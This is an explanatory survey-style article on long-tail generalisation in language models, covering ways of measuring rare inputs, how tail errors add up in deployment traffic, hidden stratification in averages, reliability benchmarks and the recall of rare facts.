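# Long-tail generalisation in language models: reliability on rare queries and its place in model building

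## What counts as a rare input

Long-tail generalisation is a language model's ability to give correct answers on rare inputs, including inputs that were not in its training data. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it writes an answer by predicting one token after another. Researchers mostly measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known right answers. The result is usually a single number, the share that the model gets right.

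A model can have high average accuracy and still fail on rare inputs. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a medical imaging model whose high overall accuracy masks its failure to detect a rare but aggressive cancer. Evaluators can find such failures by measuring performance separately on slices, which are defined subsets of the test inputs, such as the questions in Amharic. Tail evaluation means measuring a model on slices of rare inputs instead of only on average. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the slice where the model does worst.

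Developers build a model in stages, called the model-building pipeline. They select and filter the training text. In pre-training, the model learns to predict that text. In post-training, developers adjust the model to follow instructions, often using human ratings of its answers. Training produces many saved versions, or checkpoints, and choosing which version or training recipe to keep is called model selection. After release, developers monitor what users send and what the model returns. According to Badhe and colleagues, a model can lose rare knowledge at several of these stages. In pre-training, the expected adjustment that a fact causes is proportional to how often the fact occurs in the text, so the model learns rare facts only weakly. Post-training usually relies on a small set of ratings in which common topics dominate.

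### Head and long tail

Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, describes the distribution behind the phrase "long tail". It states that an item's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank in order of frequency, so the second most common item occurs about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. Suppose a service receives a million kinds of query that follow the law exactly. The 1,000 most common kinds then make up 52% of all queries. The other 999,000 make up 48%, although none of them accounts for more than about one query in 14,400. The few common kinds are called the head, and the many rare ones are called the long tail.

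Web text approximately follows such a curve. There is less evidence about the queries that users send to language models. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes coding queries as Zipf-like, with frequency inversely proportional to rank to the power 1.2, and chat queries as hardly ever repeating. It also reports that the top tenth of coding queries make up 45% of the traffic. These two figures are inconsistent, because with that exponent and a thousand distinct queries, the top tenth would make up about 83%. The paper calls its workload representative but does not name the service it came from.

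The law sets no boundary between head and tail, so researchers choose their own. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ranked entities by popularity and divided them into a head, a "torso" and a tail, each with about a third of the total popularity. Measured by votes on the film site IMDb, the head contained 767 titles and the tail more than 7.5 million, or 99.94%. Where votes and views were unavailable, the paper counted recorded facts or authored works instead, and the tail fell to about 82% of entities. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering rare factual questions, calls a question long-tail if its subject's frequency is below a chosen threshold. Two studies that report results "on the tail" may therefore have tested very different things.

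### Where the claim comes from

*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023), a paper by researchers at the University of Southern California and six other institutions, says in its abstract that it is "imperative" for language models to generalise to the long tail if people are to use them effectively for real-world queries. Its introduction ends by urging the research community to "incorporate long-tail evaluation into model building pipelines". Someone could accept the first claim, that users need good answers to rare queries, without accepting the second. They might hold that the remedy is retrieval, which lets a model look up documents before it answers, rather than a change in how developers test.

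*Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (Godbole and Jia, 2022) had already argued that a system must generalise to rare utterances to process language reliably. *In Search of the Long-Tail* also took its definition from that earlier paper, treating a long-tail statement as one to which a language model assigns low probability. This definition fits poorly with the appeal to real-world queries in *In Search of the Long-Tail*, which offers no traffic data to connect what users type with the probabilities a model assigns.

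### Four senses of "rare"

An input is rare in the most literal sense when the training text contains little about the thing asked. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measured this by running an entity linker, which matches names in text to database entries, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, it counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Counting both names together mattered because, among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, a count based on only one of the names no longer correlated with model accuracy.

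The count of matching documents is noisy. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 question-and-answer pairs, 33% of the documents held enough to answer the question, another 27% held something relevant, and the rest were of no use. They also dropped every question with a count of zero, because a zero usually meant a linking error, but this also removed questions about facts that the text really lacked. OpenAI has not published GPT-3's training data, so for that model they had to scale up the counts from an open corpus. This method has some support, since the five corpora they counted rank quiz questions in much the same order (correlations between 0.87 and 0.97).

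Plain text search takes less work than linking each mention to an entity, but it is less accurate. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) point out in *LMEnt* that a search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team "the Bills" or just "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also returns passages about the city. In their tests, the precision of text search fell as low as 27% as they retrieved more passages, while that of an entity-linked index stayed above 97%. They also found that models learn a fact better from passages that name the entity explicitly, so a model may learn one of two facts better even when their counts are equal.

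Because such counting takes considerable resources, and is impossible when the training data are secret, many researchers instead measure how well known the entity is. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, and used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure the popularity of their subjects. Other studies count the links to an entity's article or the statements about the entity in the Wikidata database. In the random sample used in *Beyond Questions* (2026), 62% of entities had fewer than 20 such statements.

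An entity's popularity is an imperfect measure of how rare a particular fact about it is, since even famous people have obscure facts about them. Some facts about obscure entities are also easy to guess. On PopQA, accuracy on questions that ask for a country was high and showed no trend with popularity, apparently because the entity's name often indicates the country.

*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares page views with training mentions for 2,000 entities, using a model family whose 7.4 trillion tokens of training text are public. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.755 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation), which the paper presents as support for treating mentions as a measure of popularity. That figure overstates how well page views track mentions, because the sample combines the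 200 least mentioned entities of each type with the 200 most mentioned. A measure that put every entity in the correct half but ordered each half at random would already score 0.75. Among the least mentioned entities the correlation was 0.10, and for people and places it was about zero. Some drop is expected in any narrow group, but the correlation among the most mentioned entities was 0.41. Page views can therefore separate head from tail but are close to useless for ranking within the tail.

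A third approach uses a language model to measure rarity. Godbole and Jia score a sentence by its log-likelihood under GPT-2, the sum over its tokens of log p(token | preceding tokens). They then divide an existing dataset, putting the lowest-scoring examples in the test set and the others in the training set, so that a system trains on the head and is tested on the tail. This division, which they call a likelihood split, needs no new annotation. The score works for whole sentences, whereas page views can only be looked up for an entity.

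Likelihood falls when a text is unusual, but it also falls with length, since each additional token multiplies in another probability below one. To control for this, Godbole and Jia grouped examples by length and took the lowest-scoring share of each group for the test set. Averaging the score per token overcorrected and filled the test set with short examples. On the task of turning questions into database queries, T5-base got 78.6% right on a random split and 60.6% on a split based on likelihoods from GPT-2 without further training. Controlling for length raised the second figure to 73.5%, so nearly three quarters of the apparent effect of rarity was due to length. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the control made the test slightly harder.

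The rest is a mixture. The low-likelihood examples contain more rare words, and the errors that Godbole and Jia read on the second task included misspellings and a few wrong labels. Human accuracy on that task also fell by up to 5.1 points, so some of the examples are harder for people.

Whether an input counts as rare also depends on which model measures its likelihood. Replacing GPT-2 medium with GPT-2 large, a model from the same family, changed between 10% and 16% of the test set. *In Search of the Long-Tail* compared OpenAI's InstructGPT with three Llama models from Meta on statements from six logical rules, and found that sets of statements with low probability under one model had low probability under the others. It concludes that one model's tail can stand in for another's. That seems fair for sets built to lie far apart in likelihood, but it does not show that the models agree on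 single inputs near the boundary. Across 22 models in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), the correlation between an entity's page views and the likelihood of its name ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, which suggests that models do vary.

The remaining sense, and the one that "real-world queries" suggests, is rarity in deployment traffic, meaning the queries that users send to a released model. Measuring it requires deciding which queries count as the same, and the result depends heavily on that decision. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, study systems that store old answers and reuse one when a new query is similar enough. With a strict similarity threshold of 0.99, such a system treated 8.6% of web-search queries as repeats; at 0.97, it treated 23.2% as repeats. For prompts from the chatbot comparison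 site LmArena, the same change raised the share from 32% to 66%. Looser thresholds also merge questions that need different answers. Sorting by topic groups queries even more broadly. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) divides real conversations into 36 topics, of which the most common, business and finance, makes up 9.3% and the rarest, fiction and fan fiction, 0.1%. A question about an unusual tax treaty presumably falls under one of the common topics, even though the question itself is rare.

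Companies that hold user traffic have reasons not to examine its rarest inputs. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the tool Anthropic uses to study conversations with its model Claude. A model summarises each conversation, and an algorithm clusters the summaries. The tool protects users by discarding every cluster that comes from too few accounts and removing anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people, but this also deletes much of the tail.

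High raw counts can also be misleading. In WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces 145,547 conversations, 4.55% of the total, to one copied prompt template. Counts also depend on which service the traffic comes from. Tamkin and colleagues found that coding was popular in all the traffic they examined, but WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts, and another public collection had many attempts to probe the models' limits.

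### Hard, foreign and hostile inputs

Rarity is how often an input occurs, and difficulty is how badly a given model does on it. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026), a paper on machines that steer through city streets, combines the two in a formula for the average risk of a model f, R(f) = Σ p(z) · r_f(z). Here p(z) is the frequency of a kind of situation z, and r_f(z) is the model's expected error in it, so an input is rare when p(z) is small and hard when r_f(z) is large. If one query in ten thousand is of a certain kind and the model fails on all of them, the average error rises by 0.01 percentage points, which is too small to notice.

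Rare questions can be easier than common ones. Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators who had the background text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The researchers suspect that questions about rare things tend to be simple and that the background articles are short.

A tail input occurs rarely in the source of the data in question, while an out-of-distribution input comes from a different source. Researchers use these terms loosely. Godbole and Jia, for example, present their splits as out-of-distribution tests but also remark that none of the examples is truly out of distribution, because annotators collected them all under one protocol. The classification also depends on which distribution is meant. A question about last week's election is ordinary in user traffic but lies outside any training text that ends a year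 earlier.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has made or altered to cause a model to fail. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a stop sign image changed slightly so that a model mistakes it for a speed limit sign. Such an input may well be rare, but an attacker can send it as often as they like, so its natural frequency doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. Li and colleagues also distinguish three things that are often grouped together as the "long tail": whole classes with few examples, valid but untypical examples of a common class, and noise such as wrong labels. A model should get the first two right, but a test set of low-likelihood examples can contain all three.

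A rare failure is a wrong or harmful output that occurs in a small fraction of runs, whether the input is rare or common. Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer in one run and a bad one in another. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, observe that outputs so unlikely that testers almost never see them will still appear once the public uses a model on a large scale. How rare a failure is depends on which prompts the model is assumed to receive. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines the failure rate as a probability under a stated distribution of prompts, and notes that a different distribution exposes different risks.

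### Four test cases

Four invented cases show how far the senses diverge.

| Case | Mentions in training text | Fame of the subject | Likelihood of the wording | Frequency in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard drug for a common disease, asked in a rare dialect | Many | High | Low | Low worldwide, high in a local service |
| A fact about an obscure village | Few | Low | Low for the name, ordinary for the rest | Low |
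| A simple sum that a model gets wrong one time in a thousand | Many | Does not apply | High | High |
| A frequent question on which every model fails | Usually many | Usually high | High | High |

In the dialect case only the wording is rare, but plentiful training text about the drug does not guarantee a good answer. Badhe and colleagues report work in which models failed in African American Vernacular English on reasoning tasks that they solve reliably in standardised English. They also cite a study of Indian languages in which performance dropped when users wrote in Latin letters, even where the models appeared to have interpreted the request correctly. A tester who selects questions by page views would still class the dialect question as a head query and expect no trouble.

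Most people mean cases like the village when they speak of the long tail, and the senses of "rare" roughly agree here. Each measure is still limited, since page views give every fact about the village the same score, and a traffic tool with Clio's privacy rules would leave the village out.

The sum is not a rare input in any of the four senses, but the model gets it wrong about once in 1,000 attempts. A benchmark that includes the sum once will almost always miss the fault, even if the benchmark is divided into slices, and only repeated runs are likely to reveal it. A service that receives the sum a million times would give about a thousand wrong answers.

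A frequent question that every model gets wrong is a hard input from the head of the distribution. An ordinary benchmark will catch it if the answer key is right, but a developer who looked only at tail slices would miss it.

### Rare facts and familiar rules

Two questions can be equally rare in the training text even though one depends on a specific fact and the other on a general rule. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford, it answered "Balliol College", but the correct answer is Churchill College, Cambridge. The pairing is arbitrary, so a model can't derive it from a principle and has to recall it, look it up or guess. If nobody has ever added two particular twelve-digit numbers, the training text won't contain their sum either, but the rule of addition is enough to work it out.

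The memorisation score, which Li and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, makes the difference more exact. A training example's score is the probability that a model answers it correctly after training on the full data, minus the probability that it does so after training on the same data without that example. The score is high if the model has learned an arbitrary fact that occurs once, since without the example it could only guess. The score is near zero if a rule supplies the answer, since removing the example hardly matters. Every score requires new training runs, which is infeasible for large models, and a fact that occurs in fifty documents gets a low score for each of them even though no rule supplies it.

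The distinction is less clear when a model can guess the answer from a partial rule. For example, the name of a village may suggest its country, and this guess is usually right. Partial rules can also produce confident errors. In an example from Badhe and colleagues, a model learns to predict that anyone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant.

Answering many real questions requires both a fact and a rule. One statement in *In Search of the Long-Tail* is that an organisation with a branch in the Tarapacá Region has an office in South America. The reasoning is no harder than inferring an office in North America from a branch in the Great Lakes Region, but it requires knowing where Tarapacá is. A model that gets it wrong may lack the fact or fail to apply the rule, and the wrong answer alone does not show which. The paper assumes that models have the facts, on the grounds that their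 training data contain practically everything on the web. Its appendix acknowledges that imperfect memory may still lower their scores, and proposes checking this by counting how often each fact occurs in the training data.

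## Why reliable use is said to require good answers to rare queries

A wrong answer about Tarapacá matters to a service only if enough people send such questions, or if the mistake costs them enough. The argument that reliable use requires good answers to rare queries has four premises:

1. Rare queries together make up a large share of what users send.
2. Models get rare queries wrong more often than common ones.
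3. Wrong answers to rare queries cost more, or people catch them less often.
4. Average scores conceal these errors.

If rare queries add up to a large share of traffic and models do badly on them, much of a model's error lies in the tail. Even if they were a small share, reliable use could still require good answers to them if errors did enough harm. The premise that average scores can hide these errors from developers supports testing on rare inputs separately, but it does not bear on how reliable a model is.

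For the premise about error rates, Badhe and colleagues report that performance falls non-linearly as a piece of knowledge becomes rarer. The other premises depend on which queries users send, what averages leave out and how serious a mistake is.

### A worked example

Suppose a service receives 50,000 types of query whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. The type with rank r then makes up 1/(11.4 × r) of the traffic, where 11.4 is the sum of 1/r over all the ranks. The 40,000 types ranked below 10,000th each account for less than one query in 100,000, but together they make up 14% of the traffic.

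Suppose also, using invented rates, that the model errs on 2% of queries from the top 10,000 types (the head) and on 20% of the others (the tail). The overall error rate is 0.86 × 2% + 0.14 × 20%, or about 4.5%, and about 62% of the errors fall in the tail. Halving the tail's error rate would lower the overall rate to 3.1%, while halving the head's would lower it only to 3.7%.

The tail's share of the errors depends heavily on the assumptions. With equal error rates, the tail would contain only 14% of the errors. It contains most of them only if the model errs at least six times as often there as in the head. The number of types and the steepness of the curve also make a large difference, as the table shows for the same invented error rates. The exponent of 1.2 is the one Wang and colleagues give for coding queries.

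| Query types | Exponent | Traffic below rank 10,000 | Overall error | Errors that fall below rank 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 | 14% | 4.5% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 32% | 7.8% | 82% |
| 50,000 | 1.2 | 4% | 2.8% | 31% |

No row is the correct one, because the number of types depends on which queries count as the same.

### Estimating what a log leaves out

A company that logs its queries can use the Good–Turing estimate to predict what share of future queries will be of types not in the log. The estimate is the number of types that occur exactly once in the log, called singletons, divided by the total number of queries in the log.

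For a type with frequency p and a log of n queries, the chance that the type is missing from the log and then turns up as the next query is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it occurs exactly once in the log is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing this by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same. Summing over all types therefore gives the estimate, which can be computed without knowing how many types exist or how their frequencies are distributed.

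A log of 50,000 queries from the first row of the table would contain about 8,500 singletons, so an estimated 17% of the next queries will be of types that the log lacks. This estimate assumes that users keep sending the same mix of queries, so a sudden news event would make it inaccurate. It also gives only their total share, without identifying any of the missing types.

Singletons matter in training data too. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers a learner that sees n labelled examples drawn from N kinds of input. The learner does not know in advance which kinds are frequent, and in the case of most interest it often cannot work out the label of one kind from the labels of others. Feldman proves that

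expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + Σ τ_ℓ × (number of kinds seen ℓ times that the learner still gets wrong),

where the sum runs over ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The weight τ_ℓ is the expected frequency of a kind that has occurred ℓ times in the data. For singletons it is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the frequency of a kind picked at random.

Feldman calculates this for a Zipf distribution with N = n = 50,000, the same numbers as in the log above. Each singleton that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error. That is about five times what a singleton from the rarest kind would add, since that kind has a frequency of only about 0.09/n. Some singletons come from kinds with a frequency near 1/n, which will come up again, and others come from kinds so rare that learning them is nearly useless. The learner can't tell which are which from one example, so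 it has to memorise all the singletons to get the useful ones.

Singletons make up about 17% of the sample, and 17% times 0.47 is 8%. Guessing among ten equally common labels would be right about a tenth of the time, which leaves roughly the 7% of extra error that Feldman reports for a learner that does not fit the singletons. Even the best possible learner errs on about 15% of inputs, because it has to guess on the kinds it never saw.

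Experiments with privacy-preserving training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example, are consistent with this account. In results that Feldman cites, such training lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Related work found that the examples on which accuracy fell were outliers or atypical.

The theorem covers models that assign labels, and it counts every error equally. If a general rule supplies the answer, or if the model can look it up, the learner does not need to memorise the example. Where the frequency distribution has little weight near 1/n, ignoring singletons adds negligible error. The theorem therefore supports the first premise for arbitrary facts with a long-tailed distribution, but it gives no reason to think that all rare queries involve such facts.

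### What measured traffic shows

The longest series of figures comes from web search. Google states that 15% of the searches it sees every day are new. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022), the share was 25% in 2007 and has stayed at 15% since 2013. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* reports that John Mueller of Google was surprised that AI systems have not raised the share. None of these pages defines "new". If Google compares exact wording, the figure includes misspellings and rephrasings of very common questions.

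Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 gives the most detailed figures on how concentrated language model use is. The company matched conversations to work tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. The least used 80% of tasks made up 12.7% of usage on its chat service, Claude.ai, and 10.5% among customers who build Claude into their own software through its API. Among tasks above 0.1% of usage, the frequencies came close to Zipf's law, with exponents of about 0.9, a slightly flatter curve than the law predicts. That fit excludes the rarest tasks, which are the ones in question here.

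These shares are close to the 14% in the worked example and to Google's 15% only by coincidence. The example's figure follows from an arbitrary choice of 50,000 types, Google's figure is the share of queries that are new to its search engine, and Anthropic's figures are for broad categories such as modifying software to correct errors. A single category of this kind contains many different queries, some of them unusual.

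Usage also changes as more people adopt a service. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports over 3,000 distinct work tasks on Claude.ai in November 2025, with the ten most common making up 24% of conversations. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that their share had fallen to 19% by February 2026, while the top ten on the API made up 33%. The share on Claude.ai fell partly because programmers moved to the API and partly because new users asked about sports, products and home maintenance.

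Usage data may also understate how much people would use a model that handled rare tasks well. Anthropic points out that a single obstacle, such as reasoning that the model cannot manage, may keep people from using it for a task at all. Some tasks may therefore be rare in the logs because the model is bad at them.

OpenAI has published the shares of ChatGPT conversations that fall into 23 very broad categories. Four of them (specific information, editing a text, tutoring and how-to advice) cover 48% of conversations, as quoted in *How2Everything* (2026). In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They clustered each country's conversations separately and found uses that OpenAI's categories do not list separately, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan and religious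 questions in Nigeria. A query type that is rare worldwide can therefore be common in one country. The donors were paid online workers, so their habits may differ from those of other users.

Researchers who want to read individual queries often turn to WildChat, which is public but unrepresentative. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* compares it with about 175,000 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, recorded between April and September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot tasks over that period. In WildChat they fell from 32% to 17%. Many tests of rare knowledge consist of short factual questions, so WildChat probably understates how much those tests matter to ordinary users.

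The first premise is therefore plausible, and it is hard to reject when query types are finely divided. No one has yet published a measurement of how much of a large chat service's traffic falls in query types below a given frequency, with queries grouped by meaning.

### What averages leave out

The model in the worked example answers 95.5% of queries correctly, but this average does not distinguish it from a model that errs on 4.5% of every type of query. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) describe a form of this problem that they call hidden stratification. The data contain groups of cases that nobody has labelled as groups, and the model may do much worse on some of them.

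Their main example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

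The model had apparently learned to use the chest drain as a sign of pneumothorax. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than the untreated cases, which are the life-threatening ones.

If both groups were compared with the same X-rays of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, about 0.91, which does not quite match the reported figure. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, but it is much smaller than the gap between the groups.

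A second model detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of them. It found only 90.0% of the subtle fractures and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone, which made up 6% and 13% of the cases respectively. The rarest fracture type in the data, with 29 cases, had a detection rate of 95.7%, which was not significantly worse than the overall rate. Small groups are at risk of lower detection rates, but their size alone does not determine how well the model performs on them.

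Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden groups. A specialist can list the relevant groups in advance and label the test data accordingly, but will miss any group nobody thought of. A reviewer can look for patterns among the errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, but a very rare group may never appear in the sample. An algorithm can cluster the cases by the model's internal representation of them. On the chest X-rays, this produced a high-error cluster in which 17% of cases had drains and a low-error cluster in which 84% did. On X-rays of bones and joints, it barely separated the known groups.

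Later work in medical imaging points to the same difficulties. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the patient data that developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds a reason clustering can fail. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation between images, so its internal representation may no longer contain the feature that separates good cases from bad ones.

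The evidence comes from image classifiers, but a similar risk applies to language models. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella observe that OpenAI's "Practical Guidance" category does not separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. A good average for that category could hide poor medical answers. Dividing a test by topic or language therefore helps only where the divisions match the areas in which the model fails.

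### Cost and detection

To support the premise that errors on rare cases do more harm, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues offer what they call a rough medical truism, that serious diseases are less common than mild ones. The untreated pneumothorax cases fit this pattern, but their results on bones and joints do not. In those results, the model did worst on degenerative joint disease, which was the most common of the three groups they labelled and, they say, is rarely a significant finding. It did best on X-rays showing metal implants, the least common group. Rarity and danger may go together in some fields, but this has to be established for each one.

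The evidence on whether readers detect errors is mostly indirect, because it describes what models write. Badhe and colleagues report that models asked about rare topics frequently produce fluent false statements instead of expressing uncertainty. Readers then lack the usual warning sign. Their survey says that post-training can teach models to hedge or decline when a question is obscure, which would make errors easier to catch. To test detection directly, an experiment would have to give people right and wrong answers on familiar and unfamiliar topics and count the errors they spotted.

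Whether users notice a wrong answer to a rare query probably depends on who they are. Someone who looks up an obscure village out of curiosity has little to check the answer against, but a resident would notice a mistake at once. Specialists send many rare queries, and they may be better at catching errors in the answers than the general public is on common topics.

Developers, unlike users, learn about errors partly from complaints. In the worked example, the most common query type makes up 8.8% of the traffic and produces about 1,750 wrong answers per million queries, even at an error rate of 2%. A type at rank 10,000, with an error rate of 20%, produces fewer than two. If one wrong answer in a hundred led to a complaint, the developer would receive about 17 complaints per million queries about the common type, but would receive the first complaint about the rare type only after about 57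 million queries on average. This difference supports the premise better than any claim about inattentive users, though it concerns how quickly developers can repair an error, not how much harm the error does.

One objection is that many errors on rare queries do little harm. A wrong answer about a minor film, for example, may not harm the user at all. The formula for average risk given earlier, Σ p(z) · r(z), treats all errors alike. Multiplying each term by c(z), the harm an error on z causes, corrects this. If a tail error does a tenth as much harm as a head error in the worked example, the tail's share of the total harm drops from 62% to 14%. If it does three times as much, the share rises to 83%. To judge how much the tail matters, a developer therefore needs both error counts and at least a rough idea of which rare queries are dangerous.

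### Failures on easy inputs

Models also fail on simple tasks, so good performance on rare inputs alone would not make them reliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind repeatedly ran 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer easily. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related variants.

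The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on every run and every variant in a family. The best score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Rojas (2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

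Some of the drop comes from the scoring rule, because a model that succeeds on 97% of independent attempts will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still the relevant one for someone who runs the same task every day.

Kelly and colleagues' choice of prompts limits what their result shows about everyday use. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. The test therefore contains more troublesome prompts than a random sample of easy questions would. Easy questions are also not necessarily common, and the paper does not show that users often ask about steaming mugs. It does show that models are inconsistent on tasks within their ability, which counts against the idea that only obscure inputs cause trouble.

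Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton reached a similar result in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats.

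One of their twelve measures is outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The measure separates consistency from ability, so a task the agent solves in all five runs scores 1, and so does one it never solves. A task it solves in three of five runs scores 0.04.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

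This sensitivity to wording makes it harder to separate common inputs from rare ones, since even a common request, such as one to cancel a subscription, may be phrased in a rare way.

The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and they gave different results for the same models. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary from the same group, warns that an agent can be reliable on open-ended tasks but struggle with structured ones, or the reverse.

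### Narrow products and declining to answer

A developer might have a model decline rare queries instead of training it to answer them. An airline's assistant can refuse everything except bookings and refunds, and a general assistant can decline when it is unsure. In the worked example, refusing every query from the tail would cut the error rate among answered queries to 2%, but it would leave one query in seven unanswered.

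Narrowing a product's scope removes many types of query but still leaves rare ones. Bookings have unusual cases, such as a refund for one leg of a trip paid for with two vouchers. The product also has to recognise out-of-scope requests, which people phrase in many ways. In the airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across all the models, even though the tasks covered only one business.

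Declining to answer works only if the model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measured two related abilities. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches the success rate. Discrimination is the probability that a successful attempt received a higher confidence than a failed one. A model in the worked example that claimed 95.5% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help it decide when to decline. In the study, calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks. On the general tasks, it did not improve noticeably and got worse in some of the newest models.

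A person who reviews each answer can also prevent harm. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. How often someone reviews the output varies by product. In Anthropic's 2025 data, 77% of API transcripts showed automated use, mostly whole tasks handed over to the model, compared with about half on Claude.ai. Anthropic reports that API automation had fallen sharply by February 2026. Review also works only if the reviewer notices the error, which is the least studied part of the argument.

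### Necessary or sufficient

Good performance on rare queries is not enough for reliable use. A model could correctly answer questions about every obscure village and still miscount coffee mugs on one attempt in thirty, or respond correctly to one phrasing of a request but not another.

Whether a product needs good answers to rare queries depends on how reliable it has to be. The tail adds its share of traffic times its error rate to the overall error rate, and better answers to common queries cannot reduce that amount. With 14% of traffic in the tail, an overall error rate of 1% requires a tail error rate below about 7%, even if the service never errs on common queries. If the target is 5%, the 20% tail error rate in the worked example is tolerable.

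Good answers to rare queries are therefore necessary for an open-ended service with a strict target and no dependable way to decline, but not for a product whose users check every answer or whose rare errors are harmless. Where a rare error could be catastrophic, an overall error rate is the wrong target. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their combined reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have a high average.

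## Recalling rare facts

A model can get a rare fact wrong for two reasons. Training may never have stored the fact in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model then needs more training text about the fact, or a document to consult. Alternatively, the parameters may hold the fact but the model fails to produce it when asked, in which case more computation or a different question may help. Researchers use "encoding" for storing a fact and "recall" for producing it. Early studies measured only the combined result of the two.

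### Counting supporting documents

Kandpal and colleagues made one of the first large measurements, using the document counts described earlier. They gave quiz questions to models of up to 176 billion parameters without letting them look anything up. The largest open model, BLOOM-176B, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

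To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model twice. Before the second run, they deleted every matching document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many matching documents but hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model already did poorly on those. The experiment is therefore good evidence that matching documents improve accuracy on common facts, but it provides little evidence about the difference between one document and ten.

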